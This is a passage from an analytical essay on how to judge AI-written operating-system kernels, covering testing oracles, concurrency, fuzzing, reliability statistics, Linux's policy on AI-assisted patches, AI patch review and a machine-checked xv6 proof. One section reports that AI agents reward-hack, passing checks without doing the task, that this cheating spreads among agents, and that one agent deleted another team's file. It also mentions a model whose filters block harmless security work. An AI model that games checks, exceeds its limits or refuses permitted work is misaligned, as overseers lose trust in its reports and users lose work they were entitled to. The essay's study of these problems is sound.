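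A successful boot also suggests, though less firmly, that current models have a good working knowledge of how kernels fit together and could get another small one to boot without much help. That seems likely, because several projects succeeded with different models and the designs are well documented. It is more doubtful that a model could build something like Ginux without an expert, or do as well on a processor with no public code to learn from. Experiments could settle both questions fairly cheaply.

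A successful boot shows almost nothing about whether a kernel is secure. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* reports that Suiche's original instruction, meant for Opus 4.8, asked for a "secure" kernel. Suiche removed that word 78 seconds later when switching to Fable, whose safety filters sometimes block harmless security work. The request behind the kernel that booted at 14:10 therefore didn't mention security, and none of the 14 self-tests Suiche describes involved an attacker.

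## What testing can establish about a kernel

Every test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the program's output is right. It can be an expected answer, a second program that does the same job, or a proof checker. Fable 5 wrote both its kernel and the kernel's 14 self-tests, so the model that produced the code also defined what the tests counted as correct.

TinyMonOS and its self-compiling tools provide the best data on how well an agent's own tests work, because Monperrus linked each fault in the agent's session to the step that exposed it.

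### TinyMonOS and its three kinds of oracle

The agent's main test booted the system in QEMU, typed commands, and compared the text on the serial port with the expected output. Whoever writes a test like this has to know the right answer in advance, so the test covers only what that person thought of.

A differential oracle gives the same input to the new program and an established one, then compares the results. For example, while the agent still had the standard tools, its linker had to produce exactly the same bytes as the existing tool `objcopy`. Testers don't have to work out the correct answer themselves, but they need a reference program they trust.

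After the agent stopped using the standard tools, it used a fixed-point oracle, which applies a program to itself and checks that the result stops changing. The agent's compiler compiled its own source code, the resulting compiler compiled the same source again, and the two outputs had to match. This test needs no expected answer or reference program, but a compiler can pass it and still translate other programs incorrectly.

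The agent ran its scripted tests 125 times. Twenty-three runs failed, and another ten gave no verdict, typically because something hung, crashed or failed to build. Fourteen of the 23 failures came while the agent was switching the build over to its own tools, so the tests stopped a lot of faulty work during a risky change.

Even so, most faults were found in other ways. Of the 113 faults in the system itself, the agent found 40 when it tried to build the code and 34 by reading what it had written. Forty-five produced no error message. In one of these, the compiler misread the code for a backspace as the letter b, so typing b acted as a backspace and `build` appeared as `uild`. In another, adding two whole numbers in the scripting language gave zero, so a loop that should have counted upwards never ended. The main test caught both because it compared the output with the correct text, whereas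 a test that only checked for crashes would have missed them.

The agent also made 12 mistakes in the checks. The test runner skipped one test because the agent had never entered the expected result. Some improvised commands printed "IDENTICAL" even though an earlier step had failed. No automatic check caught either problem, and the agent noticed them only by reading the output. Mistakes like these are especially harmful because a false pass leads the agent to move on.

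One weak test missed the multiplication bug described earlier, in which the agent's assembler left the item size out of the multiplication. Programs stored and fetched list items at the same wrong position, so the test passed. It would have caught the bug if it had compared the position with the correct value, or if a different compiler had built the code that reads the list. The agent eventually fixed the assembler but never strengthened the test.

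A kernel's own tests can miss mistakes in the same way. If a kernel saves files in the wrong format, it can usually still read them back, so the mistake appears only when another system reads the disk.

Monperrus's numbers come from one session with one model, and they count only the faults the agent found, so they don't show how many remain. TinyMonOS runs without interrupts, a scheduler or user mode, so it could not have the hardest kinds of kernel fault, such as a lost wake-up or a program reading the kernel's memory through a badly set page table.

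### Agents that pass a check without doing the task

A passing test also means less if the agent aimed only to pass it. Some of the AI-written Linux patches described earlier stopped a crash by returning before the faulty code ran. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies a check without doing what the check was meant to measure.

How often this happens varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives other rates from the tracker, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free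 up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios don't measure kernel work in particular, so 0.8% is not the chance that a kernel's tests are worthless. But a difference this large between models means that passing tests are better evidence from some agents than from others.

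Cheating may also spread when several agents share a project. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

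The obvious precaution is to keep some tests where the agent can't read or change them. Testing with outside programs such as systemd provides only some of this protection, because the agent could still write a kernel that treats one program as a special case.

### Why passing runs say little about concurrency

Even a fair test with a perfect oracle can show only whether the run that took place was correct. Electronic Design's *The Limits of Testing in Safe Systems* argues that exhaustive testing used to be adequate for simple, single-threaded programs but is not for multithreaded ones.

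Suppose two threads each carry out 20 steps. Each thread's steps stay in order, but the two sequences can mix in any way. A run is then a row of 40 slots, 20 of which belong to the first thread, and the number of possible runs is the number of ways to choose those 20:

`40! / (20! × 20!) = 137,846,528,820`

A computer that tried a million of these orders every second would need about 38 hours. A third thread of 20 steps would raise the number of orders to about 5.8 × 10^26, which would take the same computer 18 trillion years, and real threads take far more than 20 steps.

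Many of these orders have the same effect, because most steps involve only a thread's own data. If each of the two threads touches shared data in three of its steps, at most 20 orders of those six steps can differ in effect. An ordinary test doesn't systematically try all 20. The same machine with the same workload tends to repeat a few common orders, so a thousand passing runs may never include the one that loses a wake-up.

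Suiche treats the small number of boots in the 38-minute session as a strength, since the model got so much right before it ran the kernel. That is a reasonable point about the model, but fewer boots also give rare faults fewer chances to appear, which matters to someone deciding whether to trust the kernel. A kernel that fails on 22% of its boots still has about a 1 in 20 chance of booting successfully 12 times in a row.

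### What loom, Miri, property tests and fuzzing explore

Suiche names loom, Miri and property tests among the tools that could check the kernel more thoroughly.

loom is a Rust library that takes the luck out of thread order. A developer writes a small test, perhaps with two threads, and replaces the standard locks and shared variables with loom's versions. loom then controls every switch between threads. It runs the test again and again in different orders until it has covered those that could lead to different results. If one thread finds its data missing and goes to sleep while another tries to wake it, a full search will include the order in which the wake-up comes too early.

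The number of possible thread orderings grows so fast that loom suits only short tests with a few threads. It also doesn't reproduce every delay that Rust's rules allow before one thread sees another's changes, and it has no real interrupts, page tables or processor registers. It could have found Fable's late interrupt acknowledgement only if someone had first written a simulated interrupt controller that held back further interrupts.

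Miri checks a Rust program for undefined behaviour by interpreting it one operation at a time and tracking which memory it may use. It can therefore stop the program as soon as the program reads past the end of a list, uses memory it has released, or lets two threads change the same variable without coordination. In QEMU, the same program might continue with a wrong value.

Miri checks only the path that a particular run takes, although it can repeat the run with different thread orders. It is much slower than normal execution and can't run a kernel's assembly code or operate its hardware, so developers can use it on parts such as the allocator but not on the whole boot. It also doesn't detect mistakes that break none of Rust's rules, so an allocator that gave the same page to two programs could pass.

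A property test can catch that mistake because it checks a general rule instead of single examples. Here the rule might be that no page ever has two owners. The tool generates thousands of random sequences of requests and releases, checks the rule after each step, and reduces any failure to a short sequence that still causes it.

Checking a rule against random inputs can uncover combinations nobody would have thought to try, but somebody has to state the right rule. An agent that misunderstands the allocator may put the same misunderstanding into the rule. Random inputs are also poor at finding a fault that needs one exact value. If only one of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit values triggers the fault, a million random tries have about a 0.02% chance of including it.

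Fuzzing tests a running kernel from outside. Google's syzkaller, the program behind the syzbot reports on Linux, starts with a description of each system call and its arguments, so it can open a file and pass the result to the next call. It runs short sequences of calls in virtual machines and records which kernel code each sequence reaches. It keeps the sequences that reach new code and modifies them to create new ones, which takes it much deeper into the kernel than purely random calls would. Developers usually build the kernel with extra checks that report memory errors even if nothing crashes.

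syzkaller has no expected answer for most calls, so it can easily miss one that returns the wrong result without tripping any of these checks. Faults that depend on rare timing still take luck, and it can't test a driver without a real or imitation device. Ginux should be easier to fuzz than nanokrnl because it uses Linux's system calls, which syzkaller's descriptions already cover. Developers could also run each sequence on both Ginux and Linux and compare the results. That would supply the missing oracle, although they would have to allow for the calls that Ginux refuses on purpose.

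### AI that looks for bugs in kernels

Models can also look for faults by reasoning about the code, which helps find bugs that give wrong answers without causing a crash. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a tool that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do this in three stages.

The tool first works out what each function should do, mainly from the code that calls it. In the Claude C compiler, for example, one function recognised C keywords but rejected any that didn't start with one of 16 listed characters, including `nullptr`. A description based on the function alone included the faulty list as though it were intended, but one based on the calling code required the function to recognise every keyword, which exposed the mistake.

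The model then follows each function's code one block at a time to check whether it does what the description requires. If the code seems wrong, the tool has up to ten attempts to write an input for the whole system that triggers the fault, and it reports only the faults it triggers.

Ding and colleagues ran the tool on four systems written by AI agents, totaling 277,000 lines of code. It found 522 new bugs in about two days, even though developers had already done some testing of the systems. It found 339 bugs in the Claude C compiler, while a simpler version of the tool without the calling code or the step-by-step reasoning found 57 there.

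The VibeOS kernel had 23 new bugs in its 15,000 lines. Four could corrupt memory or overflow the stack, and two caused endless loops. Another made a network test fail immediately if the user set a timeout under 10 milliseconds, because a division rounded the number of attempts down to zero.

Across the four systems, the tool found 1.3 to 2.4 new bugs per thousand lines. That is within the usual estimate of one to three for software in general, and the count excludes bugs that developers had already fixed and bugs that the tool missed. Definitions of a bug differ, but these systems probably had at least as many bugs per line as typical human-written code.

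The VibeOS result is less certain than the one for the compiler. Ding and colleagues could compare the compiler's output with GCC's. For systems with no such reference, the tool compared the behaviour with descriptions the model itself had written, so some of the 23 bugs may be disagreements about what VibeOS should do. The tool also handles only sequential code, so it can't find faults in how threads interact.

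This kind of search is still a useful defence, because developers can run it before release and fix what it finds. Other defensive work on kernels includes Claude Code's repairs to GNU Mach, AI reviews of proposed Linux patches, and attempts at proof that exposed bugs in xv6.

None of these searches shows how many bugs are left, but two unrelated searches would give a rough estimate. Suppose a second tool found 20 bugs in VibeOS, including 10 of the 23 that the first tool found. If it found the same share of all the bugs, about 43%, the total would be around 46. The true number would probably be higher, because both tools would tend to find the easy bugs.

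### What failure-free hours can support

Engineers can also run a system for a long time and use the result to estimate how often it will fail. The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate, λ failures per hour. Then:

`chance of no failure in N hours = e^(−λN)`

A kernel that fails at a constant rate of 3/N per hour has about a 5% chance (e^−3) of running for N hours without a failure, and a kernel that fails more often has a smaller chance. So N hours without a failure support, at 95% confidence, the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/N per hour. They can't support a lower figure at that confidence.

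Testing is good enough for many purposes. To show that a server kernel crashes less than once a year, testers would need three years of running without a crash. A thousand virtual machines could provide that in a little over a day if their workload resembled the real one.

Testing cannot feasibly show that the most critical systems are reliable enough. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, for airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

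In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than 1.1 million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

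Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the common ones appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers had to increase total testing time almost twelvefold to make the average time between failures 3.6 times as long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

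Each fix can also introduce a new fault, so hours of testing on the old version don't fully count toward the new one. This is a particular problem for AI projects that change quickly. Ginux gained more than 12,000 lines a day, so a long test of Monday's kernel would be much weaker evidence about Friday's.

The formula also holds only if future inputs resemble those in the test. CrowdStrike's faulty driver ran for months before a new data file made it crash. A million machines running it for four months would have accumulated nearly three billion hours without this failure, roughly the amount needed to support the airliner figure. Attackers look for inputs like that file, so failure-free hours under ordinary use are very weak evidence of security.

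Computers have become much faster since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap emulation makes far longer tests feasible, but they point out that doubts about the oracle and the rest of the test equipment then matter more. The 12 faulty checks in TinyMonOS are one reason for such doubts. If there is a 1% chance that a test can't detect a certain kind of failure, another million passing runs won't reduce that chance.

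### How much other evidence adds

People rarely have to rely on testing alone, because they may also know how the developers worked, how simple the design is, and how well the system has performed in use. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a useful figure on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who follow a standard without trying to do so may miss chances to reduce risk. Ashmore doesn't expect quantifying reliability to be practical for all software.

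The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that no system can be dependable in every respect, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit. The claim "Ginux is reliable" is too vague to test, but a team could check in a few days whether Ginux runs a particular web server on a one-core virtual machine with less than one crash a year.

Combining different kinds of evidence raises confidence in a system, but slowly. Suppose a development method has produced ten highly reliable systems in ten attempts. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone with no other information should put the chance that the next attempt fails at 1 in 12. A long test without failures would raise confidence further, but not dramatically. In 2011 they concluded that the combined evidence could still fall several orders of magnitude short of some requirements. They also said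 this was not a fixed limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Methods for producing AI-written kernels have almost no track record yet.

A restricted design can make a much larger difference. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day, and testers could try each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test would shrink from 1.1 million years to about 1.3 years. Such a design might suit a simple emergency shutdown system, but a kernel can receive thousands of system calls a second, and its response to each depends on what came before.

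Kernel designers can still use a milder version of the idea. While running in kernel mode, the seL4 microkernel accepts interrupts only at chosen points, which removes most of the orders of events that testers would otherwise have to consider.

A system in actual use can run for more hours than any laboratory could test it. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. A million Linux servers together run for almost nine billion hours a year, while the new AI-written kernels have almost no history of use.

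Such a record is evidence mainly about the versions that people ran. In other branches of engineering, engineers can keep much of their confidence in a proven design after making a small change to it. This works less well for a monolithic kernel, because a few new lines in one driver can overwrite memory belonging to any other part of the kernel.

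## AI-written changes in the Linux kernel

Linux runs most of the world's servers and, as the kernel of Android, most of its phones. Many systems can therefore come to depend on a patch (a proposed change to the code) within weeks of its acceptance into Linux. Suiche and Kurtzer judged their own new kernels, but a Linux patch has to satisfy developers who know that part of the kernel and will have to maintain the result. Many AI-assisted patches now pass that review. In the version developers were finishing in October 2026, about a tenth of the changes carried a note declaring help from AI.

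### How a patch gets into Linux

To propose a change to the kernel, a developer emails a patch containing the change and a short explanation to a public mailing list and to the maintainers, the people responsible for that part of the kernel. Developers send related patches as a series, with a cover letter that introduces them. Other developers reply with objections, and the author often has to send a second or third version. Reviewers who are satisfied add a line that begins `Reviewed-by:`, and people who have run the patch can add `Tested-by:`. If the patch fixes a bug introduced by an earlier change, a `Fixes:` line identifies that change.

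The maintainer then commits the patch to their own copy of the kernel. Linus Torvalds, who runs the project, merges the maintainers' changes into the main copy, called mainline, during the first two weeks of each development cycle. Release candidates, which should contain mostly fixes, then come out weekly until the finished version is released.

A patch's author and each maintainer who passes it on must add a `Signed-off-by:` line. By signing, they certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the kernel's licence. They do not certify that the code works.

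### A human has to sign

In 2025 kernel developers discovered that they had already accepted small amounts of AI-written code. LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, reports that not everyone was happy. That year, kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed configuration files for coding assistants, and Vlastimil Babka objected that rules for people should come first. According to LWN's report on the debate, Lorenzo Stoakes, who reviews changes to the kernel's memory management, also wanted an official policy.

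The leading maintainers discussed the question at their annual summit in December. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that contributors should disclose their tools, and that purely machine-generated submissions are not welcome. Levin wrote this up as a policy, which shipped with Linux 7.0 in April 2026.

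Levin (2025), *[PATCH v2] docs* forbids AI agents to add a `Signed-off-by:` line, because only a human can legally certify the origin of code. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing and take full responsibility, which is more than the Developer Certificate of Origin itself requires. The policy also asks for a new line naming the tool and the model, such as `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`.

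Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, was already working in a similar way. It's FOSS describes a branch of his kernel code called "clanker", apparently used for AI-assisted fuzzing. The work began with the code for sharing files with Windows machines. He submitted fixes for the problems it found and told reviewers to verify everything independently.

### The dispute over the tag

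In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the `Assisted-by:` tag. A mailing-list message from Koolstra (2026) quotes Layton's exchange with Kroah-Hartman. Layton argued that many people left the tag out, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Kroah-Hartman answered that maintainers should get more people to comply, that contributors could make up a name for the model if they liked, and that if people lied about the tag, "that's on them". He wanted only a "signal" that someone had used a large language model (LLM), so that he could review the patch with that in mind. He wrote that the tag was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel.

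Christian Brauner suggested shortening the line to `Assisted-by: LLM` as a compromise in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026). The discussion showed that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before committing patches. Brauner then proposed letting each part of the kernel set its own rule.

Enforcement was the harder problem. In a thread that Stoakes (2026) joined the same day, Babka pointed out that contributors can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise, so a rule that burdens those who disclose it will discourage disclosure. Laurent Pinchart replied that hiding AI use also hurts contributors, because maintainers will stop trusting them. Stoakes had tried to penalize someone this way for what he thought was plainly "AI slop" (low-quality AI output), but other developers disagreed, and a long, draining argument followed.

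Babka's objection seems right to me as a matter of incentives, and it applies directly to Kroah-Hartman's reason for wanting the tag.

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by October Levin had made a new proposal to remove the tag. About 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate had the tag, though developers believed that far more had involved AI. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it on purpose, so reviewers could learn very little from a missing tag. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the tag.

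Pinchart still wanted clear expectations, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that he didn't understand the "idiotic concept" of telling people not to use AI for a given task, and sarcastically suggested banning compilers to make developers prove they understood their programs. He cares about whether developers understand what they submit. The comparison with compilers is only partly fair, since a compiler follows the defined rules of a language, while a model can write something plausible but wrong. Torvalds had conceded something close to this in November 2025. Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*, quotes him as saying that AI can make the result "potentially much more subtle", though he didn't think the problem was new.

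The tag's removal is now part of Linux. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026), a study of the mainline code's history, dates the commit that removed it to 13 October. Linuxiac still described the removal as a proposal on 16 October, but both can be right, because a maintainer commits a change before Torvalds merges it. Torvalds merged the original policy five weeks after it was committed.

Contributors should still disclose their use of AI, but no longer in the permanent record of changes, and a human must still sign each patch. A separate kernel document on generated content asks for the disclosure, as one July message pointed out, and Levin's proposal did not change that document. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes LWN's report that maintainers still want to know how a patch was made and suggested putting this in the cover letter.

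LPAR, a blog critical of the decision, objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI introduced a defect. The mailing lists are public, so a researcher could match some commits to their cover letters, but this will be much harder than counting tags.

### How many changes involve AI

LWN counted 31 tagged commits in Linux 7.0 and 105 among the more than 12,000 then waiting for version 7.1. Ten percent of the 7.3 commits would be about 1,850. Some of that growth must come from more people using the tag, but Torvalds has noticed the change too. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that when he published the second release candidate for Linux 7.4 on 8 November, he wrote that AI fixes had driven much of the work and that from now on "we can just take it for granted".

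Beale gives the most detailed figures, which cover fixes to code more than six months old. In the last quarter of 2025, developers made 2,395 such fixes and declared AI help in only six. In the third quarter of 2026, they made 8,183 and declared it in 2,457, or 30%. These figures call for some care because Claude models analyzed the data and wrote almost all of the paper under Beale's direction, but the kernel's history is public, so anyone can repeat the counts.

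These figures are minimums for AI involvement but not for AI authorship, because the tag could mean that a model had found the bug, traced its origin, written the patch or reviewed it. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reports that in August Torvalds credited the extra fixes to AI review, with people still writing and submitting the patches.

Developers are mainly finding old bugs, most of them written by people. From 2018 to 2025, code of a given age needed fixes at a nearly constant rate. By the third quarter of 2026, the rate for code more than six months old had roughly tripled, after Beale allowed for better record-keeping. Code committed years ago can't have got worse since, although later changes around it can expose a fault that used to be harmless. Beale calls the evidence that AI caused the rise strong but circumstantial. First-time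 authors of fixes went from writing 258 a quarter to writing 3,149, and they declared AI help in about a third of the later ones.

Many of these bugs matter. The number of fixes whose descriptions mention using memory after it was released rose from 78 a quarter to 607. The share that received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, rose from 22% to 38%. The Linux project assigns an entry to any fix that could plausibly affect security, so the entries don't show how many of the flaws an attacker could exploit.

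### Whether the fixes hold up

Beale used the `Fixes:` lines to count how often a fix itself needed fixing. The early results look good. Fixes made in March, June and September 2025 had 21 to 24 follow-up fixes per thousand within 30 days, while those from May to July 2026 had 10 to 14.

This may not mean that the newer fixes are better. These quick follow-ups stayed at around 30 a month while the number of fixes doubled and then tripled, which could happen if developers have limited time to look for new mistakes and are spending it on old code. If so, the missing follow-ups should appear within a year or two. Alternatively, old bugs may be easier to fix cleanly, or AI may have helped people write and check the patches. Beale expects data from the next several months to help distinguish between these explanations.

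Beale's figures also cover all fixes together, with no separate follow-up rate for fixes with declared AI help and no count of how many of them maintainers later reverted. The study therefore can't show whether AI-assisted fixes fail more or less often than others. Even so, the commits provide a kind of evidence that Ginux can't yet provide. Experts who could have refused the code accepted it into a system that people use, and its later faults will show up in a public record.

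### Small fixes and larger changes

The median fix with declared AI help changed seven lines. Fixes of that size were normal in Linux long before AI, so contributors don't seem to have split their work to inflate the numbers. But writing seven lines in a mature system is a different job from designing a new part of it. The changes that introduced the security bugs in Beale's data had a median of 156 lines.

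Larger changes also cause more trouble. For fixes made from 2014 to 2024, Beale found roughly this relationship:

`expected follow-ups within two years = 0.004 + 0.013 × (lines changed)^0.7`

A seven-line fix would have about 0.055 follow-ups, or one for every 18 fixes, while a 200-line fix would have about 0.53, nearly ten times as many. The formula is based on fixes written mostly by people and becomes unreliable above a few hundred lines, so it can't be used to predict how an AI-written subsystem of 10,000 lines would do. But a good record on tiny fixes is clearly weak evidence of how well such a subsystem would work.

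Torvalds's own first AI-assisted patch is more ambitious. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* reports that he posted it in October to address an old slowdown that occurs when many processor cores read the same file. If the kernel updates a shared counter every time a core reads a page of the file, each update makes every other core's cached copy out of date, and those cores have to keep fetching the counter again. Other developers had tried to fix the slowdown over the years, with mixed results.

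Torvalds's version was 23 times as fast in a synthetic test, but such a test isolates the problem, so ordinary programs should gain far less. He posted the work as a development branch, a step short of merging it. The work also had unusually expert supervision. LPAR quotes LWN's account that Torvalds ends each session with a couple of hours of cleanup, which includes making sure that the code matches its comments.

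There is still little evidence that AI can write a major new part of Linux that satisfies its maintainers. The AMD temperature driver from May is a new but small component, and OSFoundry's Linux tasks were bug fixes.

### How well Sashiko reviews patches

AI also reviews patches before maintainers accept them. The best-known system is Sashiko, which Roman Gushchin and colleagues at Google announced in March 2026. According to the announcement, quoted by Stoakes, Sashiko used Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several other lists, and Google paid for it. The project now belongs to the Linux Foundation.

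Sashiko takes a patch from a mailing list or a local copy of the code and reviews it in several stages. The Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko* compares these stages to a team of specialists covering areas such as overall design, security, the release of resources and concurrency. A concurrency check might look for two code paths that take the same locks in opposite orders, as in the io_uring bug described earlier. The model's instructions include notes on each part of the kernel, a collection the developer Chris Mason began. These notes can supply some of the unwritten rules that make Linux hard to change.

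The developers measured how many bugs Sashiko detects using 1,000 recent commits with a `Fixes:` line, each of which points to a known bug. Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs, according to the blog post *Sashiko — The AI That Catches Kernel Bugs Humans Already Missed*. Human reviewers had missed every bug in the sample, so the result shows that Sashiko would be a valuable second reviewer. It doesn't support the post's conclusion that the tool performs above the human standard, because the sample leaves out the bugs that people caught, and Sashiko might have missed many of those.

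The rate of false alarms is harder to measure. The same post puts it at about 20% at most, based on a loose manual check. Andrew Morton, who maintains memory management and wants to make Sashiko a required step there, found real bugs in about 60% of its reviews. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports Stoakes's objection that Morton's figure counts whole reviews, not single comments. Suppose ten reviews contain three comments each, and six of the reviews have one correct comment while the other four have none. Then 60% of the reviews are counted as useful, but 24 of the 30 comments are wrong, and a developer has to read them all. The 20% figure may also treat minor but accurate comments as correct, while Morton counted only bugs.

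Stoakes was open to Sashiko at first. In a March message that Gushchin (2026) quotes in a reply, he said he was going to fix some bugs it had found in his own patches and expected it to get much better. By July the argument over Sashiko had widened into one about AI, and Torvalds declared that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects", according to Ferreira (2026), in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*. The following month Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, announced funding to run Meta's models on patches. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, explains that several models examine each patch to weed out invented problems.

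### The load on human reviewers

Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, argue that review, not writing code, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. If so, agents that produce more patches will mostly lengthen the queue. Beale's figures for fixes to code more than six months old show how reviewers have coped so far:

| | April–September 2025 | April–September 2026 |
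|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 4,498 | 13,562 |
| Fixes with a recorded review | 54% | 49% |
| Reviewers | 785 | 1,188 |
| Recorded reviews per reviewer | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Fixes with a recorded test | 11.8% | 6.9% |

Review nearly kept up because more people took part and each did more, but testing fell behind. Maintainers sometimes review or test a patch without adding a line to record it, so the true shares of reviewed and tested patches are higher than the recorded ones. Even so, the drop in testing is worrying because a kernel fix can look right but fail on real hardware.

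The table counts only patches that maintainers accepted. Stoakes also saw the rest, and in November he stepped back from reviewing memory-management patches. "The amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much," he wrote, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. He estimated that slop made up about half of what he saw, if not more. In July he had said the underlying problem was that a model can generate a patch far faster than a maintainer can work out what is wrong with it. He called the issue "existential for open source" and expected that newcomers would have to start with no trust.

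One reviewer's estimate can't represent the whole kernel, but Beale's data give it a little support. The share of fixes with a CVE entry rose sharply in filesystems, networking and drivers. In memory management it fell from 27% to 22% while the number of fixes nearly quadrupled. The extra memory management patches may have been less valuable, or there may have been fewer security bugs left to find there.

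Torvalds is more hopeful. In his November announcement he passed on a report from Alexei Starovoitov that fixes to BPF were now outpacing new bug reports. Starovoitov maintains BPF, the part of Linux that runs small checked programs inside the kernel. Torvalds thought this might be a sign that the trend was reversing, but added that most other areas hadn't reached that point yet. Beale's figures run only to September and show no peak in any age group of code. They fit steady growth, accelerating growth and levelling off about equally well, so it is too early to say that the worst is over.

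### Projects that restrict AI code

Gentoo, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. Its council cited copyright risk, code quality and ethical concerns. NetBSD, a separate operating system with its own kernel, classifies AI-generated code as "tainted", meaning its origin or licence may cause problems. Developers need the core team's written approval to commit it. The Linux news site It's FOSS described both rules as still in force in April 2026.

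Copyright is probably the hardest of these concerns for a reviewer, who can spot bad code by reading it but may have no way of knowing that a model has reproduced part of someone else's program. Linux leaves that risk with the person who signs off on the code, who may not know either.

A ban is as hard to enforce as the Linux tag was, but it gives maintainers a simple reason to reject obvious violations without a long argument, which is much of what Stoakes had asked for. Gentoo's ban covers only contributions to Gentoo itself, so Gentoo's users still run the Linux kernel, including its AI-assisted fixes.

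## Machine-checked proofs of kernels, written with AI

Testing and code review can miss a bug that appears only in a case nobody tried or thought of. A machine-checked proof covers every case that its specification and its model of the machine describe. Few kernels have one, because writing one used to take experts years. In September 2026, MIT researchers Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich published a proof of the teaching kernel xv6. AI agents wrote the proof under their direction in 102 days.

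### How to prove a page allocator correct

A kernel's page allocator hands out memory in pages of a fixed size. Suppose it has two operations, `alloc` and `free`, and keeps a list of free pages. Its specification gives each operation a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards:

| Operation | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| `alloc()` | None | The caller holds a page that was free, or gets 0 and nothing has changed |
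| `free(p)` | The caller holds page p | Page p is on the free list and the caller no longer holds it |

We want to prove that the allocator never gives the same page to two owners. The usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no operation can make false. Here the invariant is that every page is in exactly one place, either on the free list once or with one owner. The proof has three parts:

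1. When the machine starts, every page is on the free list once.
2. `alloc` takes a page, say page 7, off the list and gives it to one caller. Page 7 is still in exactly one place, and no other page has moved.
3. `free` moves a page from its owner to the list. By the precondition, the page had an owner, so it wasn't already on the list.

The invariant therefore holds after any sequence of operations. There are 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible sequences of 100 requests if each is either an `alloc` or a `free`. Testing could not try them all, but the proof covers them with one argument for each operation.

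The argument fails if a caller breaks the precondition. If a driver frees page 7 twice, the page is on the list twice, and two later calls to `alloc` can give it to two programs. A proof of the whole kernel must therefore show that every call to `free` comes from code that holds the page.

On a multicore machine, two cores could still both take page 7, as described earlier. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) addresses this with a logic in which code may touch memory only if the proof shows that the code owns it. While no core is using the free list, its lock owns it. A core takes the lock by writing 1 to it and reading the old value in a single step that no other core can interrupt. If the old value was 0, the core now owns the list. If it was 1, another core has the list and this one must try again.

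Only one core can get the 0, so the rest of the proof of `alloc` doesn't need to cover the other cores. If a programmer forgot to acquire the lock, nobody could complete the proof, because the code would access a list it didn't own.

The real xv6 allocator has much the same specification, except that ownership covers each of the 4,096 bytes in a page. The kernel's startup code never checks whether an allocation has failed, so the proof counts the free pages during startup and shows that they can't run out.

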